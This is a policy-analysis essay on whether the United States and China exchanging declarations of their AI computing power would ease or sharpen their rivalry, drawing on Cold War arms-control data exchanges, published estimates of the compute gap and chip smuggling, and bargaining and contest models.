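# Would Revealing the US–China Gap in AI Computing Power Calm the Rivalry or Inflame It?

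## What a compute declaration is, and how it differs from Cold War data exchanges

A compute declaration is a formal statement by one state to another of the computing capacity it holds for artificial intelligence. The idea comes from nuclear arms control, in which the United States and the Soviet Union told each other how many missile launchers and bombers they had. The hope is that rivals who know each other's holdings will have less reason to assume the worst. The United States, the leading state, has more computing power for AI than China, the trailing state. American and Soviet totals were close when the two countries exchanged figures, but American and Chinese declarations would show a wide gap, and it is not obvious whether seeing it would calm the two governments or alarm them.

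### What there is to count

Training a large AI model and running it for users both require enormous numbers of simple multiplications and additions. Ordinary processors do these slowly, so AI accelerators are built to do them faster. The American company Nvidia sells the best-known accelerators, including the H100, and the Chinese company Huawei makes a rival line, the Ascend. "Compute" means the computing power that such chips supply. The usual measure is rated speed, the number of operations per second that the maker specifies.

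Because the chips differ so much, a bare count of them would mislead. Analysts therefore convert to H100-equivalents (H100e). They multiply the number of chips of each type by that type's speed relative to an H100, and add up the results:

H100e = n₁ × (s₁/s₀) + n₂ × (s₂/s₀) + …

where n is the number of chips of a type, s its rated speed and s₀ the rated speed of the H100. A state with 100,000 H100s and another 100,000 chips that run at 0.8 of that speed holds 180,000 H100e. The unit is convenient and rough. Rated speed varies with the numerical precision of the arithmetic, so two governments would have to settle on one precision, and it leaves out memory, the links between chips and the quality of the software. Nvidia's H200, which according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* is the most advanced processor that Chinese buyers can obtain under approved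 licences, has a good deal more memory than an H100 and the same rated speed. It counts as one H100e.

Deciding which chips to count is harder. A declaration could cover the chips that a state's government and companies own, the chips on its territory, or the chips that its companies and agencies use in other countries. It could also state what the chips are being used for. The choice can change the total a great deal. Suppose that a Chinese firm rents 20,000 accelerators in a Malaysian data centre that belongs to a Singaporean operator. Those chips are Singaporean by ownership, Malaysian by location and Chinese by use, so a Chinese declaration limited to territory could omit them without being false. This example is hypothetical, but Chinese organisations do use advanced processors in overseas data centres, and TechRadar reports that the US Commerce Department has introduced new restrictions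 on that access.

American totals have the same ambiguity, since American companies own data centres around the world. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that President Trump said in November 2026 that he would not allow these companies to build abroad. If that becomes policy, counting by owner and counting by location will give closer totals for new American capacity, though not for existing data centres.

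Governments also do not own most of these chips. A defence ministry knows how many missiles it has, but to declare its country's accelerators, a government must first find out from private companies how many they hold. A US executive order of October 2023 required companies to report large computing clusters, with their location and capacity, until Trump revoked it in January 2025. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, similarly argues in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that before the two governments can notify each other of serious AI incidents, each needs a domestic system that obliges its companies to report them.

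### What researchers have proposed

The concrete proposals come mostly from people who study verification, or how one state could check that another is keeping to an agreement. Their proposals start with a declaration.

Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) starts by establishing where the chips are at some initial date. Each state would report its stock, and inspectors would visit the data centres, count the chips and install security cameras, mainly to make sure the declared chips stay where they are. Alternatively, the count could start at the factories. Scher and Thiergart would rather follow chips through the supply chain than search for secret data centres, because the supply chain is narrow, secret sites may be hard to detect, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites.

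Once the stock of chips is known, each data centre would keep a registry of how its chips have been used. Scher and Thiergart call this "compute accounting", and it resembles an audit. Ten thousand accelerators provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a thirty-day month. If verifiers can confirm that permitted work took up 7 million of them, 200,000 remain, so the site cannot have run a forbidden training run that needs more than that. In practice, it is difficult to account for all the chip-hours. Verifiers might have to re-run part of the work on machines that both sides trust. Several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each could also share a large run, so even fairly small sites would need watching.

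The scheme in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also centres on use. The paper uses "declared" to mean self-reported, preferably through technology that keeps the underlying models, data and code confidential. Verifiers must then establish that the declared uses are what the state claims and that there are no undeclared ones. To rule out undeclared uses, they must account for all the computing in known data centres and check that there are no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. The paper describes six largely independent methods of verification: security features inside the chips, taps on the data that passes between chips, sensors that record power use and other signals, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. Baker and colleagues judge that the methods that rely on people could begin with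 relatively little preparation, but that states could probably evade the technical ones until research has advanced substantially. A declaration of holdings would particularly help the search for hidden chips, because inspectors cannot tell that chips are missing without a stated total to compare with what they find.

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, published a draft treaty titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would give each party 120 days to inventory its AI chips and bring its clusters under monitoring, with a threshold of only 16 H100e. The inventory would support strict limits on training more capable systems.

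In all three proposals, the declaration is a baseline, the starting figure for later checks on compliance with a limit or a rule. A state could also declare its compute purely as a confidence-building measure, a step meant to reduce mistrust without limiting what anyone holds. This also has a precedent in the Vienna Document of 1990, in which European states, the Soviet Union and the United States agreed to exchange information each year about their forces in Europe. The document itself set no ceiling on those forces.

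When a declaration serves as the baseline for an agreement, a false figure breaches that agreement, and each side has a material interest in what the figure is. A state gains by understating its stock of computing power if it faces a fixed ceiling, and by overstating it if it faces a proportional cut. A declaration made only to build confidence binds nobody. It can work only by influencing what the recipient believes, which makes it easier to offer but also easier to dismiss. The hope that disclosure alone might steady the US–China rivalry rests on this nonbinding kind of declaration, but the Cold War exchanges that people usually cite in support of it were baselines.

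### How the Soviet–American exchanges worked

In the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which ended in 1972, the negotiators worked from American figures for both sides because the Soviet delegation supplied none. SALT II, signed in June 1979, came with a memorandum of understanding that set up an agreed data base, in which each government stated how many weapons it had in every category the treaty limited. Both agreed to update the numbers at the regular sessions of a joint commission. The unit for missiles was the launcher (a silo or a submarine's tube), largely because each side could count launchers by satellite, but not missiles in storage or warheads under a nose cone.

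The memorandum to START I, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of July 1991, went much further. It listed the weapons base by base, with coordinates, site diagrams and technical data on each type of missile. It also covered warheads, using a rule that counted every missile of a given type as carrying the same number, regardless of how many it actually carried. The parties were to update the data every six months and notify each other of changes in between, and inspectors were to visit the bases to check the initial figures.

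| Declared holdings | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| SALT II data base, June 1979: launchers of land-based intercontinental missiles | 1,054 | 1,398 |
| Launchers of submarine-based missiles | 656 | 950 |
| Heavy bombers | 573 | 156 |
| Total | 2,283 | 2,504 |
| START I memorandum, September 1990: deployed missiles and heavy bombers | 2,246 | 2,500 |
| Warheads attributed to them | 10,563 | 10,271 |

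The Soviet total in 1979 was about 10 per cent higher than the American one. In 1990 the Soviet Union led by 11 per cent in missiles and bombers, and the United States led by 3 per cent in warheads. The two forces were made up very differently. In 1979 the Americans had nearly four times as many heavy bombers, while the Soviets had a third more land-based launchers. But because the totals were close, each government could describe the result at home as equality.

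They also made it possible to set a single ceiling for both sides. SALT II would eventually have limited each to 2,250 launchers and bombers, 33 fewer than the United States declared and 254 fewer than the Soviet Union declared. The treaty never entered into force, though both governments broadly observed its limits for some years. The 1972 agreement had instead frozen missile launchers at unequal levels, with the higher numbers on the Soviet side. The US Congress responded with the Jackson amendment, a resolution asking that no future treaty leave the United States with lower limits than the Soviet Union. This reaction suggests that equal limits mattered a great deal, since Congress objected to a visible inequality in one category of weapon even though American bombers and warheads offset it. A declaration that showed one side far behind in the main measure would presumably be even harder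 to present to a domestic audience.

Parity is the largest difference between the two cases, but there are others. By 1979 both superpowers had been photographing each other's silos from orbit for well over a decade, so the declared figures contained few surprises. Accelerators are harder to track from orbit because they sit inside buildings, fit in a lorry and change hands commercially. The United States and the Soviet Union also could manage the danger only with each other, whereas the leading state in AI may be able to act alone. Scher and Thiergart note that if export controls on chips and strong security around AI models preserve the American lead, the United States could govern the most advanced AI through domestic regulation, at least in the short term, without an agreement. A leader in that position has less to gain from an exchange than either party had in 1979.

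### Where governments stand

As of December 2026, no government appears to have made a compute declaration to another or publicly proposed one. The most likely forum would be the AI dialogue that the United States and China set up in September 2026, but its known agenda covers other topics.

The first session took place during trade talks in the United States, China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and US treasury secretary Scott Bessent led it. After a later summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The White House said the next meeting would come by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz,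 2026). The American text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text uses "AI". The two governments would have to agree on many more terms to make a compute declaration work, starting with the definition of an accelerator.

Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed three likely topics for the November dialogue in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*: common grades of AI risk, rules for reporting incidents, and a place for AI governance in wider international exchanges. In a speech on 10 November, reported in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". This is the language of confidence-building, but he applied it to testing and the incident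 channel. Neither description of the agenda includes an exchange of figures on chips.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told reporters the next day that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI but gave no details, KJZZ reports. Bessent later said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement after the talks included that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

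The Taiwanese news site UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed the formal exchange, due by November, for the 27th and were preparing for it through their trade-consultation channels. Caixin's commentary of 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the exchange as forthcoming and proposed that the next topic be what developers must do before they release a system. It remains unconfirmed whether the session took place or what it produced. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

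The setting may matter as much as the agenda. Arms-control delegations negotiated the SALT data base, whereas the AI dialogue is part of a trade process in which American chip restrictions are in dispute. If China disclosed a figure for its accelerators there, that figure would immediately become evidence of whether those restrictions work. Expectations are low in any case. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. He also thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to talk. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, says the gap is small enough for China to believe it can catch up, which complicates cooperation.

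### The question in a form that evidence could answer

Both remarks concern beliefs about the gap, and a declaration can affect the rivalry only by changing such beliefs. Its effect therefore depends on which state would change its beliefs, in which direction, and what that state would then do differently.

A declaration can raise one of a rival government's estimates while lowering another. Governments usually have both a best guess of a rival's computing power and a worst-case estimate, which they use for planning and set at the high end of what the rival might secretly have. In an invented example, Chinese planners think the United States most likely has 10 million H100e, but they plan against 16 million because they cannot rule out hidden government clusters. Washington then declares 12 million, publicly or in confidence, and Beijing believes it. China's best guess rises by 2 million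 and its worst-case estimate falls by 4 million. The pressure eases if Chinese policy was based on the worst case, but if it was based on the best guess, China has just learned that it is further behind than it thought.

A trailing state that reaches the second conclusion might accept its position. It might turn to catch-up racing, meaning extra spending, haste or risk-taking to close the gap, which in China's case could include smuggling chips. Or it might consider preventive action, meaning sabotage, coercion or attack now to stop an expected loss of relative power. A declaration could also change the leading state's beliefs. An American government that found China weaker than it had feared could relax its export controls, or decide that they were working and tighten them. Most of these responses would leave traces in budgets, customs seizures, licensing decisions and military deployments,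 which makes the question testable. If satellites, sales records and spies have already brought each side's estimate close to the truth, a declaration will change very little in either capital.

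## How wide the gap is, and what a declaration would add

Chip makers report their revenue, customs offices record shipments and commercial satellites photograph data centres, so outsiders can already estimate how much computing power each country has. Their estimates of the American advantage range from about 3:1 to 49:1. Most of that spread comes from counting different things, and China is not close to parity in any of the estimates.

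### What the published figures count

The newest broad estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the chips and data centres behind AI. It combined customs records with figures for domestic production to work out where accelerators end up. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which dates the estimate to October 2026, reports that about 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips that China makes itself, a ratio of about 7 to 1. The estimate counts compute by location, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that a machine's location does not settle who uses it.

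The gap is wider when measured by ownership. Chinese companies held just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent, a ratio of nearly 14 to 1 even without counting other American owners. Google alone had about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the total, which implies a world stock of around 20 million. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that a chip the AI developer Anthropic rents from Amazon counts as Amazon's.

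China's 5 per cent share is low partly because it counts only chips from Nvidia, its American competitor AMD and Huawei that mainland customers bought openly. It leaves out smuggled chips, chips that Chinese firms rent abroad, and chips from smaller Chinese makers such as Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a two-part study in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, puts these smaller makers' combined output at about 200,000 H100e. Adding Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggled chips raises China's share to about 9 per cent, close to the 10 per cent in the import data, so the two measures conflict less than they seem to.

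A plain count of chips makes the gap look much smaller. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, projected that the United States would have 14.3 million accelerators and China 4.6 million at the end of 2025, or about 3 to 1. It too left out smuggled chips and rented foreign ones. Many of the chips it counted for China are slow. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within American export limits, so it has only about 15 per cent of the H100's rated speed. By ChinaTalk's estimate, China bought roughly 1.5 million H20s, which add up to only 224,000 H100e. The CSIS paper acknowledges that faster American chips make the real gap larger. Its total for China also included chips that had not yet been delivered. It assumed 1.9 million Ascend chips, but ChinaTalk later estimated about 1.25 million.

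Rated speed, by contrast, understates the H20, which has a great deal of memory bandwidth. Bandwidth matters for inference (running a finished model for its users), and ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better at inference than the H100. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index of inference capacity that takes account of memory and the links between chips. By this measure, capacity for AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while rated speed grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Even if the two governments agreed on every chip each side had, they could still disagree about the ratio because it depends on the measure used.

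The choice of numerical precision can more than double the measured gap. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, compared only the compute that each country would gain from chips produced in 2026, assuming no exports to China and no smuggling. The American advantage was 21 to 1 or 49 to 1, depending on whether the analysts rated Nvidia's Blackwell chips by their 8-bit or 4-bit speed. These ratios are high partly because they exclude the Nvidia chips that China acquired in earlier years.

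In October 2026 the Russian technology site ServerNews reported another estimate from the same institute, that the United States has roughly 16 times as much compute as China for training AI models. *China's AI runs on American chips*, a podcast transcript published by 80,000 Hours in December, gives the same ratio for AI computing power without limiting it to training. The difference matters because inference takes up much of the world's compute.

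| What the figure measures | Date | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of accelerators (CSIS) | End of 2025, projected | 14.3 million | 4.6 million | 3 to 1 |
| Compute by location (Epoch AI) | Added since 2022, published October 2026 | 72% | 10% | 7 to 1 |
| Compute by owner (Epoch AI) | End of 2025 | 71% (five companies) | Just over 5% | Nearly 14 to 1 |
| Compute for training (Institute for Progress, in ServerNews) | October 2026 | – | – | 16 to 1 |
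| New production only (Institute for Progress) | 2026 | – | – | 21 to 1 or 49 to 1 |

### What satellites can show

Analysts estimate national totals mainly from sales and trade records, but for single sites they can also use photographs. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

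Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish press account, describes the method. The analysts counted and measured the cooling equipment on satellite images to estimate how much heat the site can shed, and therefore how much electricity it can use. They then estimated the chips inside from Huawei's sales, allowing for the delay between sale and installation, at about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, or 81,000 H100e in total. As a check, they compared their power figure with the capacity of the electrical substation and the backup generators.

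The photographs also help to date the site's growth. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) treats one building as operational from May 2026 because its cooling fans were turning and cars were parked outside. Another followed in August, raising the site's total from 41,000 to 81,000 H100e. The amount of hardware inside is less certain. Epoch AI assumes that 76 per cent of the space for chips is in use, a rate reported for the wider Horinger area. If the buildings were full, the site would hold about 107,000 H100e, or 9 per cent of Colossus 2.

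Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) attributes 123,000 H100e, about 11 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity, to another data centre in Inner Mongolia that is larger than Horinger. Its chips "possibly" belong to ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. That uncertainty would matter in a declaration, because a photograph of a cooling tower does not show who owns the chips or what they are running.

### How analysts estimate smuggled chips

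American export controls created a market for smuggled accelerators, and neither buyers nor sellers report them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e (90 per cent confidence interval) had reached China illicitly by the end of 2025. The median is 660,000, roughly a third of China's total. The estimate covers hardware physically moved into China and excludes rented foreign compute.

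A smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and then find a buyer in China, so Epoch AI estimated the traffic at both ends. At the supply end, it collected allegations from indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025. These total nearly 300,000 H100e, about 90% of it from two cases. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, of which Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

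Epoch AI discounted these figures because some allegations may be false and some of the chips may never have reached China. It then scaled them up to account for undetected smuggling. Based on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, it assumed that between 10 and 80 per cent of smuggling is detected, with a median of 25 per cent. This gave a median estimate of about 530,000 H100e.

The buying-side estimate multiplied the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each sells. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 vendors, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for buyers who bypass the vendors. Its median was about 700,000 H100e. The combined estimate gave more weight to the supply-side result because indictments contain specific quantities.

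Nobody knows whether chip smugglers get caught about as often as tax evaders, and that uncertainty accounts for much of the width of the final range. A single case can also change an estimate substantially. ChinaTalk's median for chips smuggled in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after news of the Supermicro case. Its cumulative figure of 452,000 is well within Epoch AI's range, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because both estimates are partly based on the same earlier model by the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank.

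Trade statistics provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a mismatch that Epoch AI considers consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At the prices in the Supermicro case, where $2.5 billion bought about 141,000 H100e, the $3.2 billion difference would buy around 180,000, so this one route would account for a little over a quarter of the median estimate. But the two customs offices may classify or value the same goods differently, so the mismatch is better evidence that the route exists than of how much passes through it. China recorded the higher figure, which suggests that Beijing already has some of the data it would need for a declaration.

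### Whether smuggled chips could change the ranking

Varying the smuggled stock while holding everything else fixed shows its importance more clearly. Both countries' figures must have the same date because stocks are growing so quickly. The amount of new compute sold worldwide doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, the American company Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100e of TPUs, Google's own accelerators, which is probably more than China's whole stock at the end of 2025.

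Take the end of 2025 as the common date. The five American companies held 71 per cent of about 20 million H100e, or 14.2 million. For China, Epoch AI equates the 300,000 H100e of alleged smuggling with a quarter of what the country had bought legally or made itself, which puts that open stock at 1.2 million. If S is the smuggled stock in millions of H100e, then:

US–China ratio = 14.2 ÷ (1.2 + S)

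| Smuggled stock (H100e) | China's total (H100e) | US–China ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 million | 11.8 to 1 |
| 290,000 (low end) | 1.49 million | 9.5 to 1 |
| 660,000 (median) | 1.86 million | 7.6 to 1 |
| 1.6 million (high end) | 2.80 million | 5.1 to 1 |

The United States stays far ahead across the whole range of smuggling estimates. China would have needed 13 million smuggled H100e to match it, about eight times the high end of the range. Rented chips do not close the gap either. ChinaTalk estimated in April 2026 that Chinese firms had access to about 1 million H100e in foreign data centres, and at most 1.8 million. Even if the highest figures for smuggling and renting are both right, and all the rented chips come out of the American total, the United States still leads by 2.7 to 1. The calculation also omits American owners outside the five companies, such as Elon Musk's xAI,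 which alone had roughly as much compute as the median smuggled stock. This omission outweighs the 200,000 or so H100e missing from the Chinese side.

Smuggled chips could still put China over a legal limit. In December 2025 John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on China, proposed limiting China's total AI compute to 10 per cent of American capacity, according to ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*. On the figures above, China was at 8.5 per cent without smuggled chips and between 10.5 and 20 per cent with them. Under such a limit, the outcome of a dispute over the smuggled stock would determine whether China could buy any more chips.

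### What outsiders still cannot see

Epoch AI's ownership figures do not separate military or government clusters from commercial ones in either country. For China, even the civilian data are incomplete. US Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat their data on Chinese AI clusters as a lower bound because they cover only verified systems.

Rented compute is almost as obscure. In the spring ChinaTalk attributed more than a third of China's compute to foreign data centres. In November its *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* used a new model and put the share at about a fifth overall, but a third of the compute suitable for training the most advanced models. Washington may soon know more, because the Commerce Department's rule of 16 November requires a licence to supply chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than about 760 H100e. If the department enforces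 the rule, applicants will have to identify their customers, and the American government will learn about a large part of China's compute without Beijing declaring anything.

Owning chips is also different from using them. In the second part of the ChinaTalk study, Nick Corvino tried to infer China's stock from its workloads. He estimated that serving Chinese users keeps 237,000 H100e running continuously, which requires about 431,000 installed chips because they are not always busy. Training adds 128,000, for a minimum of roughly 558,000. To allow for idle, reserved and uninstalled chips, he then assumed that only 20 per cent of the fleet is working at any moment, and reached 2.8 million H100e. That matches the newsletter's count of chips, including rented ones, but it depends heavily on the 20 per cent assumption. His own range of 10 to 30 per cent would put the total between 1.9 and 5.6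 million.

The CSIS paper argues for watching whether China can gather enough chips for at least one laboratory to match the leading American ones, rather than watching national totals. A declared total would not show this. Colossus 2 has well over half as much compute as all of China had at the end of 2025, and ChinaTalk doubts that competing Chinese companies would pool enough chips to match it. Smaller concentrations are plausible. The Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode (2026). Epoch AI rates that chip at about half an H100, so the cluster would have nearly as much compute as Horinger has now. DeepSeek reportedly means to use it to serve customers and has no current plan to train models on it. To detect a change of plan, an outsider would need figures for each developer's use of chips. Epoch AI now estimates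 these for the leading laboratories in a separate data set, described in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

### What official confirmation would add

An official number is of little use unless its terms are defined. A reader of the ChinaTalk study pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). If the figure refers to 8-bit arithmetic, it equals about 800,000 H100e, less than China is thought to have acquired openly. If it refers to 16-bit arithmetic, at which an H100 is half as fast, it equals about 1.6 million H100e, enough to include some 400,000 that were smuggled.

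Once the two governments had settled the definitions, a declaration would mainly add common knowledge to a good outside estimate. A fact is common knowledge between two governments when both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on. Officials in Washington and Beijing can read Epoch AI's figures today, but neither side can be sure that the other accepts them or uses them to plan. Once Beijing had declared a total, both governments would know what China claimed, and neither could pretend otherwise. The actual size of China's stock would become common knowledge only if Washington believed the claim.

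A government also has to defend any number it declares. ChinaTalk could cut its estimate of China's rented share without much embarrassment, but a state that revised its declaration as sharply would appear to have lied or lost count. A leaked invoice or a photograph of an unlisted data centre would contradict the government itself. China's total would also indicate how much computing power had been smuggled, because outsiders have a fair idea of its legal purchases and domestic production. Declaring 1.9 million H100e for the end of 2025 would amount to admitting that about 700,000 had been smuggled.

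Even a credible number might not change many minds. Zilan Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently shown Chinese AI models behind American ones, yet people in Washington keep describing China as catching up. She attributes this to a fear that the tests miss some hidden Chinese advantage. Her evidence is about what models can do, but a count of accelerators could raise the same suspicion.

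An honest Chinese declaration would remove much more uncertainty than an American one, unless Beijing is worried about how Washington uses its chips. American holdings are easier to estimate because the main sellers publish their accounts. Epoch AI infers Nvidia's shipments from its revenue and prices, and has checked the result against the company's disclosure of 7 million chips shipped. World production also limits how much the United States could be hiding. If the world had 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 and China had at least 1.5 million, the American stock could not exceed 18.5 million, about 30 per cent above the holdings of the five companies. The uncertainty about China is larger, with a high-end figure 50 per cent above the central one, or about two and a half times the central one if rented chips are included.

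## The case that disclosure calms worst-case fears

Based on the figures above, Washington cannot tell whether China had access to 1.9 million or 4.6 million H100e, but it has to choose a policy anyway. The strongest case for a compute declaration is that this kind of uncertainty is itself dangerous, because it can lead rivals to reject bargains that would suit them both and to arm against forces that do not exist.

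### How uncertainty about strength causes conflict

War is destructive, so two governments that could foresee its outcome would usually do better to agree on that outcome without fighting. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asks why they sometimes fail to. Suppose two states are dividing $100, and a war would cost each $20 and give the winner the full $100. If each is certain it would win, each expects to gain $80 from war and will accept no less in a negotiation. Their demands add up to $160, so no division can satisfy both. If they instead agreed that one side had a 70 per cent chance of winning, that side would expect to gain $50 from war and the other $10, so both would prefer to war any split that gave the stronger side between $50 and $90.

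Fearon traces this mutual optimism to private information. Rational governments that knew the same facts should reach the same estimate of who would win, so if their estimates differ, each must know something that the other does not. By sharing what they know, they could agree on an estimate and find the bargain. A similar disagreement could arise over AI chips without any war. If Washington expects its export controls to force concessions from Beijing within a year, while Beijing expects its own factories to make the controls irrelevant by then, neither will compromise. Reliable figures for Chinese production would show that at least one of them is wrong.

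Governments often keep facts about their strength private because they have reasons to mislead. Fearon argues that a state may exaggerate its strength to deter a challenge or win concessions, or conceal it because disclosure would make its forces more vulnerable. To declare their computing power honestly, the US and China would have to overcome the same incentives.

Even honest figures would settle only part of what the two governments disagree about. Fearon shows that war can break out between states that agree entirely about their relative power, if one misjudges how much the other would endure over the disputed issue. Analysts may also draw different conclusions from the same complicated facts, so both governments could accept that the United States has 14 million H100e and still disagree about what that is worth in a war. Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) replies that Fearon's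 conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. Many rivals are uncertain about each other for decades without fighting, so a declaration could at best reduce a risk whose size nobody knows. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's reasoning to AI and treats private information as a smaller danger than his other explanation for war, that states cannot make binding promises.

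### Planning for the high end

Military planners have to allow for what a rival might have, because underestimating it could be disastrous, while overestimating it only costs money. This can greatly increase the compute they think they need, even when the best guess is reassuring. Suppose Washington wants five times as much compute as China. On the central estimate of China's stock at the end of 2025, about 1.9 million H100e, the United States would need 9.3 million, and the five largest American owners alone had 14.2 million. On the highest estimates of smuggled and rented chips, it would need 23 million, more than the whole world had.

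If American officials plan around the high estimate of China's computing power, they will press for more data centres, tighter controls and fewer delays. Beijing sees these measures but not the estimate behind them, and may take them as preparation for something more hostile than insurance. It then adds to its own stock or hides more of it, which seems to confirm the American fear. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma. The usual example is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when Americans were alarmed by a Soviet lead in missiles that turned out not to exist. A believable Chinese declaration would interrupt this cycle by bringing the high estimate closer to the true figure.

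### What each government might learn

A declaration could relieve Washington's fear of a large hidden Chinese cluster. Even the main American supplier has been a poor guide to how many of its chips are in China. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had long denied that anyone was diverting the company's most advanced chips there, but WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that he told senators in December that he now believes smuggling is taking place. If Washington could rule out a hidden cluster, American officials would find it easier to let developers spend another month testing a model before release. However, formal models of technology races do not all predict that a competitor with a comfortable lead will be more careful.

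Beijing might discover that it had overestimated the American lead, but probably not by much, since world chip production limits how much computing power the United States could be hiding. It might instead learn that it was further behind than it thought and decide that racing to catch up was futile.

Economists who study contests call this the discouragement effect. In a standard model, often named after the economist Gordon Tullock, two rivals compete for a prize, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their combined effort. If the trailing rival must pay c times as much as the leader for the same effort, each of them spends in equilibrium:

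spending = prize × c ÷ (1 + c)²

If the prize is worth $100 billion and both sides have equal costs (c = 1), each spends $25 billion. If the trailing side's costs are seven times as high, each spends about $11 billion and the leader wins seven times out of eight. The trailing side spends less because another billion dollars would barely raise its chance of winning. The leader, facing a weaker challenge, also gains less from spending more. A government that had wrongly assumed equal costs would therefore cut its budget by more than half when it learned the truth.

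Under the same formula, disclosure could instead increase China's spending. If Beijing had believed that its disadvantage was 14 to 1, it would have spent about $6 billion, and on learning that it was only 7 to 1, it would spend nearly twice as much. A declaration relieves China's fear if China had overestimated the gap and discourages China from racing if it had underestimated the gap, so the same figure cannot do both.

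Discouragement also depends on the value of the prize staying the same. If seeing the gap convinced Beijing that losing would mean permanent subordination, Beijing would value victory more highly, and a prize 2.3 times as large would bring spending back to $25 billion. The model also leaves out the possibility that a state losing one contest will enter another. In Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026), the Chinese telecoms analyst Xiang Ligang accepts that the gap between the best Chinese and American models could last for some time, but argues that China can match or beat the United States at making practical AI affordable. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a House committee, likewise describes a Chinese policy that emphasises efficiency, adoption and robotics over a race to human-level AI.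 A discouraged competitor would behave roughly this way, but Chan also attributes the policy to official priorities, and limited access to chips would push Chinese companies towards efficiency even if Beijing were not discouraged.

### The dispute over Huawei's output

American officials have already had to make policy with conflicting estimates of Chinese capacity. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress that Huawei could make just 200,000 Ascend chips that year. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reports that he also warned against a false sense of security because China was catching up quickly. He was defending a request for $303 million for his bureau, including money for nearly 200 enforcement agents, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). Both statements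 helped his case, because together they suggested that the controls worked but needed more money.

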